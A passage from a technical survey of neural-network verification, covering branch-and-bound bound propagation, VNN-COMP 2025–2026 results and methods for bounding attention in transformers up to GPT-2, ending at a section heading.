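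For CORA's method, the second part is simple to check. In an example from the paper, the tool removes three neurons. Two are always 0, and the third is between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5. Their combined effect on the output is therefore between −0.55 and −0.45. The checker repeats this multiplication and confirms that the abstract network includes that interval. It does this for every layer, and can use exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors.

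The first part could also be shorter than a proof about the original network. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and an abstract network usually has fewer neurons. To save time, the tool would produce the two parts only after an ordinary run had found no violation. As of June 2025 the design had not been implemented, so nobody had measured how large the certificates would be or how long they would take to check.

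### Why merging has not become the main method

Merging removed a much smaller share of a network than localization removed from some chip designs. NARv's final networks for ACAS Xu kept between 70 and 90 percent of the hidden neurons. Ladner and Althoff report that an earlier method, which grouped neurons with similar behaviour on a dataset, also had to keep 80 to 90 percent of the neurons to guarantee a bound on the error. A likely reason is that the layers are densely connected. Merging two neurons with different weights nearly always introduces an error, and later layers can magnify it.

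The speed-ups are also relative to older verifiers. Elboher and colleagues compared their tool with Marabou, and Liu and colleagues compared theirs, NARv, with Marabou, Planet and CEGAR-NN. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test NARv with verifiers based on bound propagation. According to Ladner and Althoff, state-of-the-art verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a query into cases and computes bounds for each. The published results therefore don't show that merging would make those verifiers faster.

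It might help them less because they already use the ranges that made NARv's freezing and CORA's reduction effective, and their bounds tighten as the input region shrinks. CEGAR-NN also starts a new verification run after each refinement, whereas branch and bound can keep the cases it has already settled.

CEGAR-NN's way of sorting neurons also fails for attention in a transformer, because it requires that raising a neuron's value always moves the output in the same direction. In attention, raising one entry of a query raises a score if the matching entry of the key is positive and lowers it if that entry is negative, and that entry's sign can change with the input. CORA's method doesn't need this sorting, so it could in principle shrink a transformer's feedforward parts, but only if a verifier can first bound the values that attention passes to them.

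## Neural networks: refinement by splitting cases

Verifiers that use branch and bound keep every neuron in the network and simplify only the activation functions. For a given set of inputs, they replace each unstable ReLU with two straight lines and use these to calculate how close the output could come to a violation. If the result is too pessimistic to give a proof, they split the query into two cases and try each separately. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed that the best tools were converging on this method, running on graphics processors (GPUs).

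### Two lines in place of a ReLU

Suppose a verifier knows that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If z cannot change sign, the neuron is linear over this range and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier uses the bounds

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the tightest straight upper bound over the whole range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its best slope depends on the rest of the network. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 has a true minimum of 0 for x between −1 and 1. A lower line with slope 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −1/2, while a slope of 1/2 gives exactly 0. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons step by step to improve the final bound. It can stop at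 any point because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound.

Bound propagation combines these lines across the network. Bollig's small network for the larger of two numbers computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, once its two stable neurons are simplified away. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the upper bound takes four steps:

1. The neuron's input, x₁ − x₂, lies between −1 and 1.
2. The upper line is therefore (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.
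3. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound on the output of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.
4. This expression is largest when both inputs are 1, so the output is at most 1.5.

The true maximum is 1. A cruder method that records only each neuron's range would add the ReLU's largest value, 1, to the largest value of x₂, also 1, and get 2. The linear bound is tighter because it includes how the neuron depends on x₂, so the x₂ terms partly cancel. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this for each layer, since it needs the range of a neuron's input before it can draw the two lines.

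### A false alarm and a split

The lines lose information when several neurons depend on the same input. Here is a small example, with x between −1 and 1:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x)
y  = h1 - h2
```

The output y is always 0, so the property y ≤ 0.25 is true. But the relaxation allows h₁ to be as high as (x + 1)/2 and h₂ as low as αx. At x = 0, it allows h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.5 looks possible. Running the real network on x = 0 gives y = 0, so this is a false alarm. Changing the slope α doesn't remove it, because the lower line passes through the origin for every α.

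The verifier now splits on whether h₁ is active:

- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x. With a slope of 1, h₂ is at least x, so y ≤ 0.
- If x < 0, then h₁ = 0. With a slope of 0, h₂ is at least 0, so y ≤ 0.

Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is complete. The first Boolean program for the spinlock routine failed in the same way as the analysis before the split, because it allowed two tests of the same x to disagree. SLAM restored the connection between the tests with the predicate x > 0, and the predicate "h₁ is active" restores the missing connection here.

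| Step | SLAM | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Boolean program with one bit for each predicate | two lines for each unstable neuron |
| Check | explore the Boolean program | compute a bound on the output |
| Test the counterexample | look for values that make the C code follow the path | run the network on one input |
| Refine | add predicates from the contradiction | split on the sign of one neuron's input |

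SLAM had to discover its predicates, whereas a network verifier starts with a complete list, one for each unstable neuron, and only has to choose their order. The list is finite, so the loop must end, but n unstable neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Each split removes only one neuron's error. Errors in other neurons can still cause the same false alarm, so a single split doesn't always eliminate it, whereas a CEGAR refinement does.

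For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input region instead, using predicates such as x₁ ≥ 0.5. Halving the range of each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs gives 32 boxes. A network that takes small colour photographs can have 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers of image networks usually split on neurons.

### Choosing the next neuron

Most verifiers score the unstable neurons and split on the one with the highest score. A standard score, BaBSR, uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the result. Another method, FSB, tries out promising splits and measures the improvement, which takes longer per split. Neither uses the counterexample from the failed proof.

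In a March 2026 paper, Li and colleagues changed this by treating branch and bound explicitly as a CEGAR loop. Bound propagation gives a lower bound on the margin in the form w·x + b. Over a box, this expression is smallest at a corner, where each input takes its lower limit if its weight in w is positive and its upper limit if the weight is negative. The verifier uses this corner as a candidate counterexample, which takes almost no extra computation to find. If the real network behaves correctly there, the verifier looks for the neurons whose lines are furthest from the real ReLU.

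In their example, neuron A has an input between −2 and 18, and neuron B has one between −4 and 4. A method that chooses the neuron with the widest input range would split on A. Suppose A's input is 8 and B's is 0 at the counterexample. A's upper line gives 9 when the true value is 8, an error of 1. B's upper line gives 2 when the true value is 0, an error of 2. If both neurons affect the output equally, splitting on B removes the larger error.

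The score multiplies this error by the neuron's influence on the bound. It counts only errors in the upper line, because the verifier can already adjust the lower line's slope. On queries that both versions solved, ignoring the lower line reduced the average number of branches from 976 to 9 on a deep network and from 1,334 to 227 on a wide one.

Li and colleagues built the method into α,β-CROWN and compared it with the two existing scores on three networks for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) and one for handwritten digits. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the mean time.

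| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 6 (0), 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s |
| Digits | 911 (0), 8.5 s | 996 (0), 9.6 s | 651 (0), 8.4 s |

BaBSR and the new method have nearly the same medians, so a few hard queries account for the large differences in their means. The new method needed far fewer branches than BaBSR on the deep network, but more than 1.5 times as many on the wide one. FSB, which ignores the counterexample, needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was fastest on three.

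A further test suggests that the counterexample was not the main source of the improvement. When Li and colleagues measured the errors at the centre of the input region rather than at the counterexample, the mean number of branches rose only from 8 to 11 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the wide one. When they kept the counterexample but measured influence by the real network's gradient, the number on the deep network exceeded 300,000. A neuron that is off at the counterexample has a gradient of zero there, so this version assigns it no influence even if its upper line caused the false alarm.

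### Getting more out of each split

When a verifier assumes that a neuron is active, it limits which inputs are possible, which may narrow the ranges of other neurons. Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN made little use of this because they computed the ranges of hidden neurons only once, at the start. Recomputing them for every case would have taken too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) introduced a faster way to update them.

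In the two-neuron example, the case x ≥ 0 reduces the input region from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. This also narrows the range of h₂'s input, so h₂ becomes stable without being split. In general, each split gives a linear condition on the inputs. The output bound gives another, because the verifier can discard any part of the region where that bound already proves the property.

Zhou and colleagues use these conditions in two ways. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1, a condition requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, and a neuron's input is also x₁ + x₂. Without the condition, the upper bound on that input is 2.

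- Relaxed clipping shrinks the box. Neither input can exceed 0.5, so the bound falls to 1. One smaller box serves every neuron.
- Complete clipping keeps the condition itself and finds the exact bound, 0.5. It needs a separate calculation for each neuron.

With one condition, complete clipping finds a lower bound on a·x subject to g·x + h ≤ 0 by adding β(g·x + h) to a·x, for some β ≥ 0, and minimising the sum over the box. The added term is never positive where the condition is true, so this minimum is a valid lower bound for any such β. The best β is either 0 or a value that makes some coefficient a_j + βg_j zero, so the verifier can find it by sorting those values. In the example, a·x is −x₁ − x₂ and the added term is β(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). With β = 1 the inputs cancel and leave −0.5, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5. With several conditions, the verifier adjusts one β at a time.

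A GPU can do this for many neurons and cases at once. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a round took 0.0028 seconds, while a leading commercial solver for linear programs took 2.47 seconds to get bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations.

They then counted the cases α,β-CROWN examined on three sets of queries where it splits the input region. The sets cover the stability of a drone controller, the ACAS Xu networks, and networks for databases and video streaming. The times are totals for the queries the verifier proved.

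| | Drone controller | ACAS Xu | Databases and streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 7.2 million, 281 s | 4.4 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the drone controller, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96 percent but the running time by only 27 percent, because each remaining case took longer. On the database and streaming networks, it halved the number of cases but made the verifier slower. Clipping produced only one additional proof across the three sets, on ACAS Xu.

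Clipping helped more on harder control problems, which require a proof for a large region of a system's possible states. α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to prove one drone controller stable within three days. With relaxed clipping it succeeded after 58 hours, and with complete clipping after 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping succeeded, after 29 hours.

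On image classifiers, clipping combines well with BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN that derives extra linear constraints from cases it has already settled. These constraints can rule out other combinations of splits, much as IC3 generalises from one unreachable state to a clause about many. Out of 200 queries on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the verifier proved 119 with neither extension, 121 with BICCOS, 126 with clipping and 131 with both. At most 168 were provable, so the verifier with both extensions missed up to 37 provable queries.

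### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Seven tools completed VNN-COMP 2025. Most queries had a time limit of a few minutes or less. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the regular track (95 percent). It proved the property in 1,493 of these and found a violation in the other 1,082.

This share depends heavily on one set of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers with roughly 4,000 parameters each. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, but the proof covers only the classifier that takes the vector as input. Without this set, α,β-CROWN solved 92 percent of the remaining queries. All 124 queries it failed to solve concerned image classifiers. It solved 64.5 percent of the CIFAR-100 queries, though its developers, who proposed that benchmark, had removed the easiest ones.

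The extended track consisted of benchmarks that fewer teams had voted for. α,β-CROWN solved 606 of its 749 queries, or 81 percent. The track included the competition's largest network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 queries about VGG-16 and found a violation in the other. Some of these queries allowed changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values.

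The next largest networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that could vary, and another group had up to 67 million parameters and two inputs. Two small vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters but 3,072 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved only 125 of 200 queries about them. The results are not directly comparable, because the proposers had removed queries that simple bound propagation could prove or an attack could refute, but they do show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a query is.

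### Wrong answers

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When tools disagreed, the organisers required the tool that reported a violation to supply the input that caused it. They ran the network on that input, but because of rounding, some inputs violated the property on one computer and not on another. The organisers therefore published a main ranking that required an exact violation and an alternative that allowed an error of one millionth.

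| Tool | Solved, main ranking | Wrong, main ranking | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox's figures matter less than the others because it tests many inputs and treats the absence of violations as strong evidence rather than proof. One benchmark consisted of 50 queries, each with a violation that the proposers had hidden from standard attacks. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. All 30 proofs were wrong, yet the main ranking counted them as correct.

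The CIFAR-100 results contain a similar contradiction. Of 200 queries, the main ranking credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 violations, so it must have accepted both answers for at least 19 queries. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. NNV includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of these errors.

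*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules for the July 2026 competition. A counterexample input had to lie exactly within the allowed region. If its output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the input could not invalidate another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore get credit for opposite answers in borderline cases.

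The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries and added VGG-16 and the vision transformers. α,β-CROWN again placed first of 13 tools, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a GPU with several older techniques. SuperSimple, which only runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, came ninth.

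Neither competition required certificates for proofs, though Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Language models now write most of the code for some verifiers, which is another reason to require certificates.

Timeouts remain common outside the competition's selected queries, even on networks trained to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries on six such image classifiers. It timed out on 2,994, or 5 percent. That is close to SLAM2's rate of 5.8 percent on checks that needed its refinement loop, but many of the image queries were trivial because the network misclassified the unchanged image. On one of the wider networks, the verifier timed out on 1,433 queries, about one for every six images the network classified correctly.

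### What GPUs and attacks add

SLAM settled most driver checks with a few rounds of refinement, each of which could involve many calls to a theorem prover. Branch and bound instead uses a very large number of simple rounds. Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and cases can be processed in parallel. In the 22-hour proof for the drone controller, α,β-CROWN examined about 14,000 cases per second. Bradley's IC3 made a similar change in hardware verification, with about 4,200 small queries per second, but each clause it learned could exclude many states. In plain branch and bound, the result for one case doesn't help settle others, so BICCOS and NeuralSAT add ways to learn from settled cases.

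Rounding errors are also more of a concern on GPUs, where verifiers often use 32-bit numbers for speed. PyRAT's developers describe its bounds as safe against rounding errors when it runs on a CPU, but they don't say the same of its GPU mode.

The other advantage network verification has over driver verification is gradient-based attacks, such as the one CLEVEREST uses. These attacks work because a network's output usually changes gradually with its input. In a driver, a small change to a value often has no effect unless it switches the program to another branch. A network verifier can run an attack first to avoid spending time trying to prove a false property.

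However, a failed attack doesn't shorten the proof. On CIFAR-100, the best version of α,β-CROWN left up to 37 of the 168 potentially provable queries without a proof. Faster hardware is of limited help with such queries. If a proof has to consider every combination of splits, a verifier that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time.

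## Transformers: bounding attention

Attention multiplies queries by keys and then attention weights by values, and both factors in each product vary with the input. Softmax computes a whole row of weights together, so raising one score lowers the weight of every other position. Layer normalization, which most transformers also use, subtracts the mean from each token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation, which also depends on the input.

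Splitting cases helps less with these steps than with a ReLU, because a product is still curved after a split. Each split reduces the error without eliminating it, so refinement isn't guaranteed to end, as it is on a ReLU network.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

Suppose a verifier knows that one entry q of a query lies between a and b, and that the matching entry k of a key lies between c and d. Then q − a and d − k are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out (q − a)(d − k) ≥ 0 gives one upper bound on qk, and multiplying out (b − q)(k − c) ≥ 0 gives another:

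qk ≤ dq + ak − ad

qk ≤ cq + bk − bc

The graph of each right-hand side is a plane, so bound propagation can use it much as it uses a straight line above a ReLU. The same reasoning gives two lower bounds, qk ≥ cq + ak − ac and qk ≥ dq + bk − bd.

If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the upper planes for their product are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1 but the first plane gives 3, an error of 4. The second plane is exact at that corner but has an error of 4 at the opposite corner. If a verifier could use the lower of the two planes at every point, its largest error would be 1, at q = k = 0, where both planes give 1. Halving the range of q to [0, 1] changes the planes to q and 1 − q + k and reduces that largest error to 0.5.

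However, bound propagation needs a single plane for each product, because carrying both planes forward would make the number of combinations grow exponentially. On the box from −1 to 1, every upper plane is wrong by at least 2 somewhere. The constant 1, the average of the two planes, is never wrong by more than 2.

With 128 tokens and a width of 512, a transformer also has too many products for splitting them one by one to be practical. Each layer has 128 × 128 × 512, or about 8.4 million, query–key products, and as many products of attention weights and values. The largest branch-and-bound proof for the drone controller examined 1.1 billion cases, enough to cover every combination of about 30 splits. Splitting an entry of a query instead would affect 128 products at a time, but each layer still has 65,536 of these entries. Verifiers of whole transformers mostly try to choose better planes.

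### Choosing a plane for each product

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published the first verifier for transformers in 2020. It uses the first plane for every product. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms between −1 and 1. Values that share a noise term can partly cancel, as the x₂ terms did in Bollig's network. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT was faster than the 2020 method but did not give better verification results. These methods targeted encoders, which read a whole text at once. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) verifies the decoder-only type used for language models, but with a single layer.

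Shi's group showed that their plane has the smallest possible average error over the box. Huang and colleagues point out that the second plane has the same average error, and so does any weighted average of the two. A verifier can therefore choose a different mix for each product and adjust it step by step to tighten the bound on the final output, without increasing the average error.

The experiments used sentiment classifiers with up to three layers and an attention width of 256. One word's embedding could vary within a ball, and the verifier searched for the largest radius at which it could still prove that the classification would not change. Because attention mixes the positions, changing even one word makes every position uncertain from the second layer on. The average radius was between 0.3 and 10 percent larger than with the 2020 method. Proving one instance at a fixed radius took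 up to 100 seconds on the three-layer models, compared with at most 21 seconds for the 2020 method.

Huang and colleagues also tried planes that touch a curved upper bound, which on the box from −1 to 1 is 1 − (q − k)²/2. In all 18 of their comparisons of average radius, these planes did worse than the mixed planes, probably because each one lies on or above one of the mixed planes everywhere in the box and so cannot give a tighter bound than the best mix.

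### BuFFeT

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at the same family of planes by a different route. Their tool, BuFFeT, starts from the lower of the two upper planes U₁ and U₂ and writes it with a ReLU:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

This expression is exact but not linear. BuFFeT replaces the ReLU with a line of slope α below it, as verifiers do for ordinary ReLU neurons, and gets (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. Setting α = 0 gives U₁, the plane from 2020, and setting α = 1 gives U₂. The lower planes work the same way. Verifiers can now choose planes for attention with the methods they use to choose slopes in ReLU networks.

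BuFFeT has two variants. The rule-based one computes the range of U₁ − U₂ and picks the first plane if the range extends further below zero than above it, or the second plane if it extends further above. As the paper states it, this rule cannot decide between the planes from the ranges of q and k alone, because over the whole box U₁ − U₂ always runs from −w to w, where w is the product of the two widths. In the example, it equals 2(q − k), which runs from −4 to 4. But the variant gave different results from the 2020 method, so its program must either compute tighter ranges or break ties.

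The optimized variant starts with random slopes and adjusts them together using Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks. Each step raises the lower bound on the margin between the correct class and the other one, and the run stops once that bound is positive. In one example, the 2020 method could not prove the property, but BuFFeT did after about 800 steps.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on film reviews and five on Yelp reviews. Each group of five had four standard transformers, with one, two, three and six layers of width 512, and one TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each classifier had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400. Each task was to find the largest radius within which one word's embedding could vary without changing the classification. The table gives the average time per task for the film-review classifiers.

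| Model | 2020 method | BuFFeT, rule-based | BuFFeT, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

With one layer, both variants verified radii about the same as the 2020 method's or slightly larger. With six layers, the rule-based variant verified radii up to 1.8 times as large, and the optimized one up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the verified radii were up to about 2.7 times as large. These multiples are best cases, so they are compatible with the much smaller average gains that Huang and colleagues found with the same planes on shallower models. The optimized variant did worse than the 2020 method on only one task. BuFFeT's only outside baseline was the 2020 method.

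Liu and colleagues call their method, BuFFeT, abstraction refinement, but unlike CEGAR, it doesn't run the real network on candidate counterexamples or use them to decide what to refine. It uses the bound itself to decide how to change the slopes. If the bound stays negative, the run is inconclusive. BuFFeT never splits the problem into cases, so it avoids the exponential growth of branch and bound.

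The standard models also used normalization that leaves out the variance, so the verifier does not have to handle a division. The radii are distances in embedding space, where the ball around a word may contain few or no other words.

### The best possible bound from score intervals

Once a verifier has bounded the products, it has an interval for every attention score. It then has to bound the weighted sum of the values. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves this step exactly when the values are fixed.

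In a small example, three positions have the values 1, 2 and 4, and e raised to each score lies between 1 and 3. Each position's weight then lies between 1/7 and 3/5.

- Giving every position its lowest weight leads to a lower bound of (1 + 2 + 4)/7 = 1, but these weights add up to only 3/7.
- Requiring the weights to add up to one raises the bound to about 1.69.
- The true minimum is 1.8. The first exponential is 3 and the other two are 1, which gives (3 × 1 + 2 + 4)/5.

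To find this minimum, we can vary one exponential, y, and hold the others fixed. The weighted sum is then (cy + A)/(y + D), where c is the value at that position and A and D are constants. As y increases, this expression only rises, only falls or stays constant, so its minimum is at one end of y's interval. K positions give 2ᴷ combinations of ends, but a low weighted sum needs high scores where the values are low and low scores where they are high. After sorting the positions by value, the verifier only has to find where to switch from high scores to low ones, which leaves K + 1 candidates. In the example, these give 7/3, 9/5, 13/7 and 7/3.

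Rezazadeh and Davoodi also show that no sound method can get a better bound from the score intervals and fixed values alone. They built the procedure into CROWN, the bound propagation method on which α,β-CROWN is based, and tested it on small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. On classifiers that tell handwritten zeros from ones, with each pixel allowed to vary by 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20.3 to 77.8 percent with 16 patches, and from 46.5 to 92.5 percent with 49. With all ten digits and 16 patches, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

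The gain was smaller when the network also had a feedforward part after attention. On pictures of clothing, with a variation of 0.02, combining the new bound with ordinary CROWN raised the proved share of all test images from 5.6 to 14.0 percent. The network classified 71 percent of the images correctly.

Branch and bound did no better than the new method on most of these problems. On one set of attention blocks with only four positions, it proved 50 percent of the queries with a limit of ten minutes each, while the new method proved 62.5 percent. Across the blocks compared, branch and bound averaged between 268 and 395 seconds per query, and the new method averaged less than a tenth of a second.

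Even an exact softmax bound can become useless as the input gets longer. The remaining error comes mainly from the score intervals, which do not capture how the scores depend on one another and on the values. In a test on synthetic attention problems, the method proved 18 percent of queries with four positions, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128. All the image classifiers had a single transformer block, and Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that they did not test deep transformers with layer normalization.

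### Where the difficulty lies

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that these lost connections, rather than softmax, make attention hard to verify. The results concern one attention head and a single number computed linearly from its output. If the query is fixed and only the keys and values vary, the exact worst case takes polynomial time to compute. If the query and even one key both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard.

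The easy case shows what the query adds. The number in question is a weighted average,

(Σ eˢʲ hⱼ) / (Σ eˢʲ),

where sⱼ (written sʲ in the exponent) is the score of position j and hⱼ is its value in the direction of interest. This average can exceed a number λ exactly when the sum of eˢʲ(hⱼ − λ) can exceed zero. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token. A verifier can therefore maximise the terms separately and search for the λ at which their sum is zero. A varying query affects every score at once, so the terms are no longer independent.

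If each word can change only to another word on a short list, the problem is easy again, because the verifier can solve the fixed-query problem once for each candidate query. But this works only for a single head that takes the words directly as input, since in later layers a head's inputs are the result of earlier attention.

Ataei proves that when the query and the keys vary continuously and a score can vary by a little more than 1, no polynomial-time method can always give an answer accurate to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. For smaller variations, Ataei's certificate introduces a new variable for each product and arranges these variables in one matrix. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, a condition that the true products always satisfy and that links them to one another. Halving the variation cuts the certificate's error to about a quarter.

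Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768. Every token vector that a head read could move by a fixed fraction of its length. The table gives the median error for a head reading five tokens, as a percentage of how far the head's output could actually move. The table also includes α-CROWN, a form of bound propagation with adjustable slopes, for comparison.

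| Movement of each token | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 172% | 9.8% |

The certificate was tighter in every case. Computing it took a median of 22 seconds per head, and 382 seconds when the head read 13 tokens, while α-CROWN took less than a second per head.

Splitting also worked at this scale. Ataei splits the range of a whole score. In GPT-2 small, each score is a sum of 64 products, so one split affects all of them. When tokens could move by 1 percent, using 24 solver runs per head reduced the median gap between the certificate and the worst output found from 8.7 to 2.0 percent. As with ReLU neurons, the choice of split matters. Many of the largest errors are at positions whose values are too low to affect the worst case, so removing those errors doesn't improve the bound. A rule that estimated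 how much each split would improve the bound left less than half the gap left by a rule that chose the largest error.

### Worst cases that cannot happen together

Bound propagation is looser because it bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases, even if no single input produces them all. In layer normalization, for example, suppose a token's vector of 768 entries moves within a ball of radius ρ. The squared changes sum to at most ρ², so they contribute at most ρ²/768 to the variance. A verifier that bounds each entry separately has to allow a square of nearly ρ² for every entry, so its bound on this contribution is 767 times too large.

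Ataei proves that better slopes cannot remove this kind of excess. The theorem concerns the curved part of a computation, which is what remains after subtracting its best linear approximation at the original input. For entire GPT-2 blocks, the median predicted overestimate of this part was a factor of 140, and at small radii the measured factor was 1.3 to 2.3 times the predicted one. On single heads, up to 500 steps of slope optimization hardly changed how α-CROWN compared with the certificate. BuFFeT also bounds one product at a time, so the theorem probably limits how much more optimization can tighten its bounds.

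Another way to keep the connections is to store the products as polynomials. If q and k both equal x, a number between −1 and 1, their product is x², which is never negative. The planes for qk don't account for q and k being equal, so they allow −1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of zonotope whose noise terms can be multiplied, so it keeps x² as it is. But multiplying two of these zonotopes also multiplies their numbers of terms. When the bounds were carried through GPT-2 small layer by layer, the method proved nothing about the second layer.

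For later layers, Zhang and colleagues therefore replace everything before the layer with one linear approximation and an error term. With eight tokens of width 768, the input has 6,144 uncertain numbers. The approximation keeps the 128 that matter most and adds the rest to the error term.

### Guarantees for GPT-2

Most of these results concern whether, for a given head and position, the same token still receives the most attention when every entry of every token's embedding can change by up to ε. The last two rows of the table concern the model's choice of next token. The share of cases in which attacks find no violation is an upper limit on the share any verifier could prove.

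| Model and property | ε | Certified | No violation found by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, most-attended token, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, most-attended token, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, most-attended token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 small, next token, against the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-2 small, next token, against the full vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% | not given |

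GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and each of its inputs took about 45 minutes.

Only the first row contains strict proofs. The other results depend on the error term of the linear approximation. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that bounds this term, but they estimate it from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. They call the results sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 combinations of input and radius. However, samples can miss the largest error, so the certificates for deeper layers and for the next token are strong evidence rather than proofs.

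The only deterministic guarantee left for GPT-2 small concerns where its first-layer heads attend. It can still distinguish heads that look alike on ordinary inputs. Earlier research had found two first-layer heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name, allowing changes of up to ε = 0.0005. They proved that the most-attended token stays the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. These changes are very small, since even an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 covers only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token.

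Deterministic proofs about a transformer's final output concern smaller models. BuFFeT's classifiers have six layers and roughly 9 million weights, excluding word embeddings, and the proofs allow only one word to vary. α,β-CROWN verified VGG-16, which is much larger but has no attention.

The vision transformers in the verification competition were smaller still. Larger ones have received different kinds of guarantees. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) covers ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and gives guarantees about which pixels an explanation marks as important. Randomized smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an image, and its guarantees hold only with high probability. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives exact formulas for how far an image's meaning can shift before its label changes, but it describes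 the shift in embedding space, so the proof starts after the transformer has processed the image.

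## How cost grows with size, and networks trained to be verified

Deterministic proofs about a transformer's output exist for models with up to roughly 9 million weights. A language model with a few billion weights is several hundred times larger. How much harder it is to verify depends on three separate factors: the time and memory needed for one pass of bound propagation, the looseness of the resulting bounds, and the number of cases a verifier must check to make up for that looseness.

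### One pass

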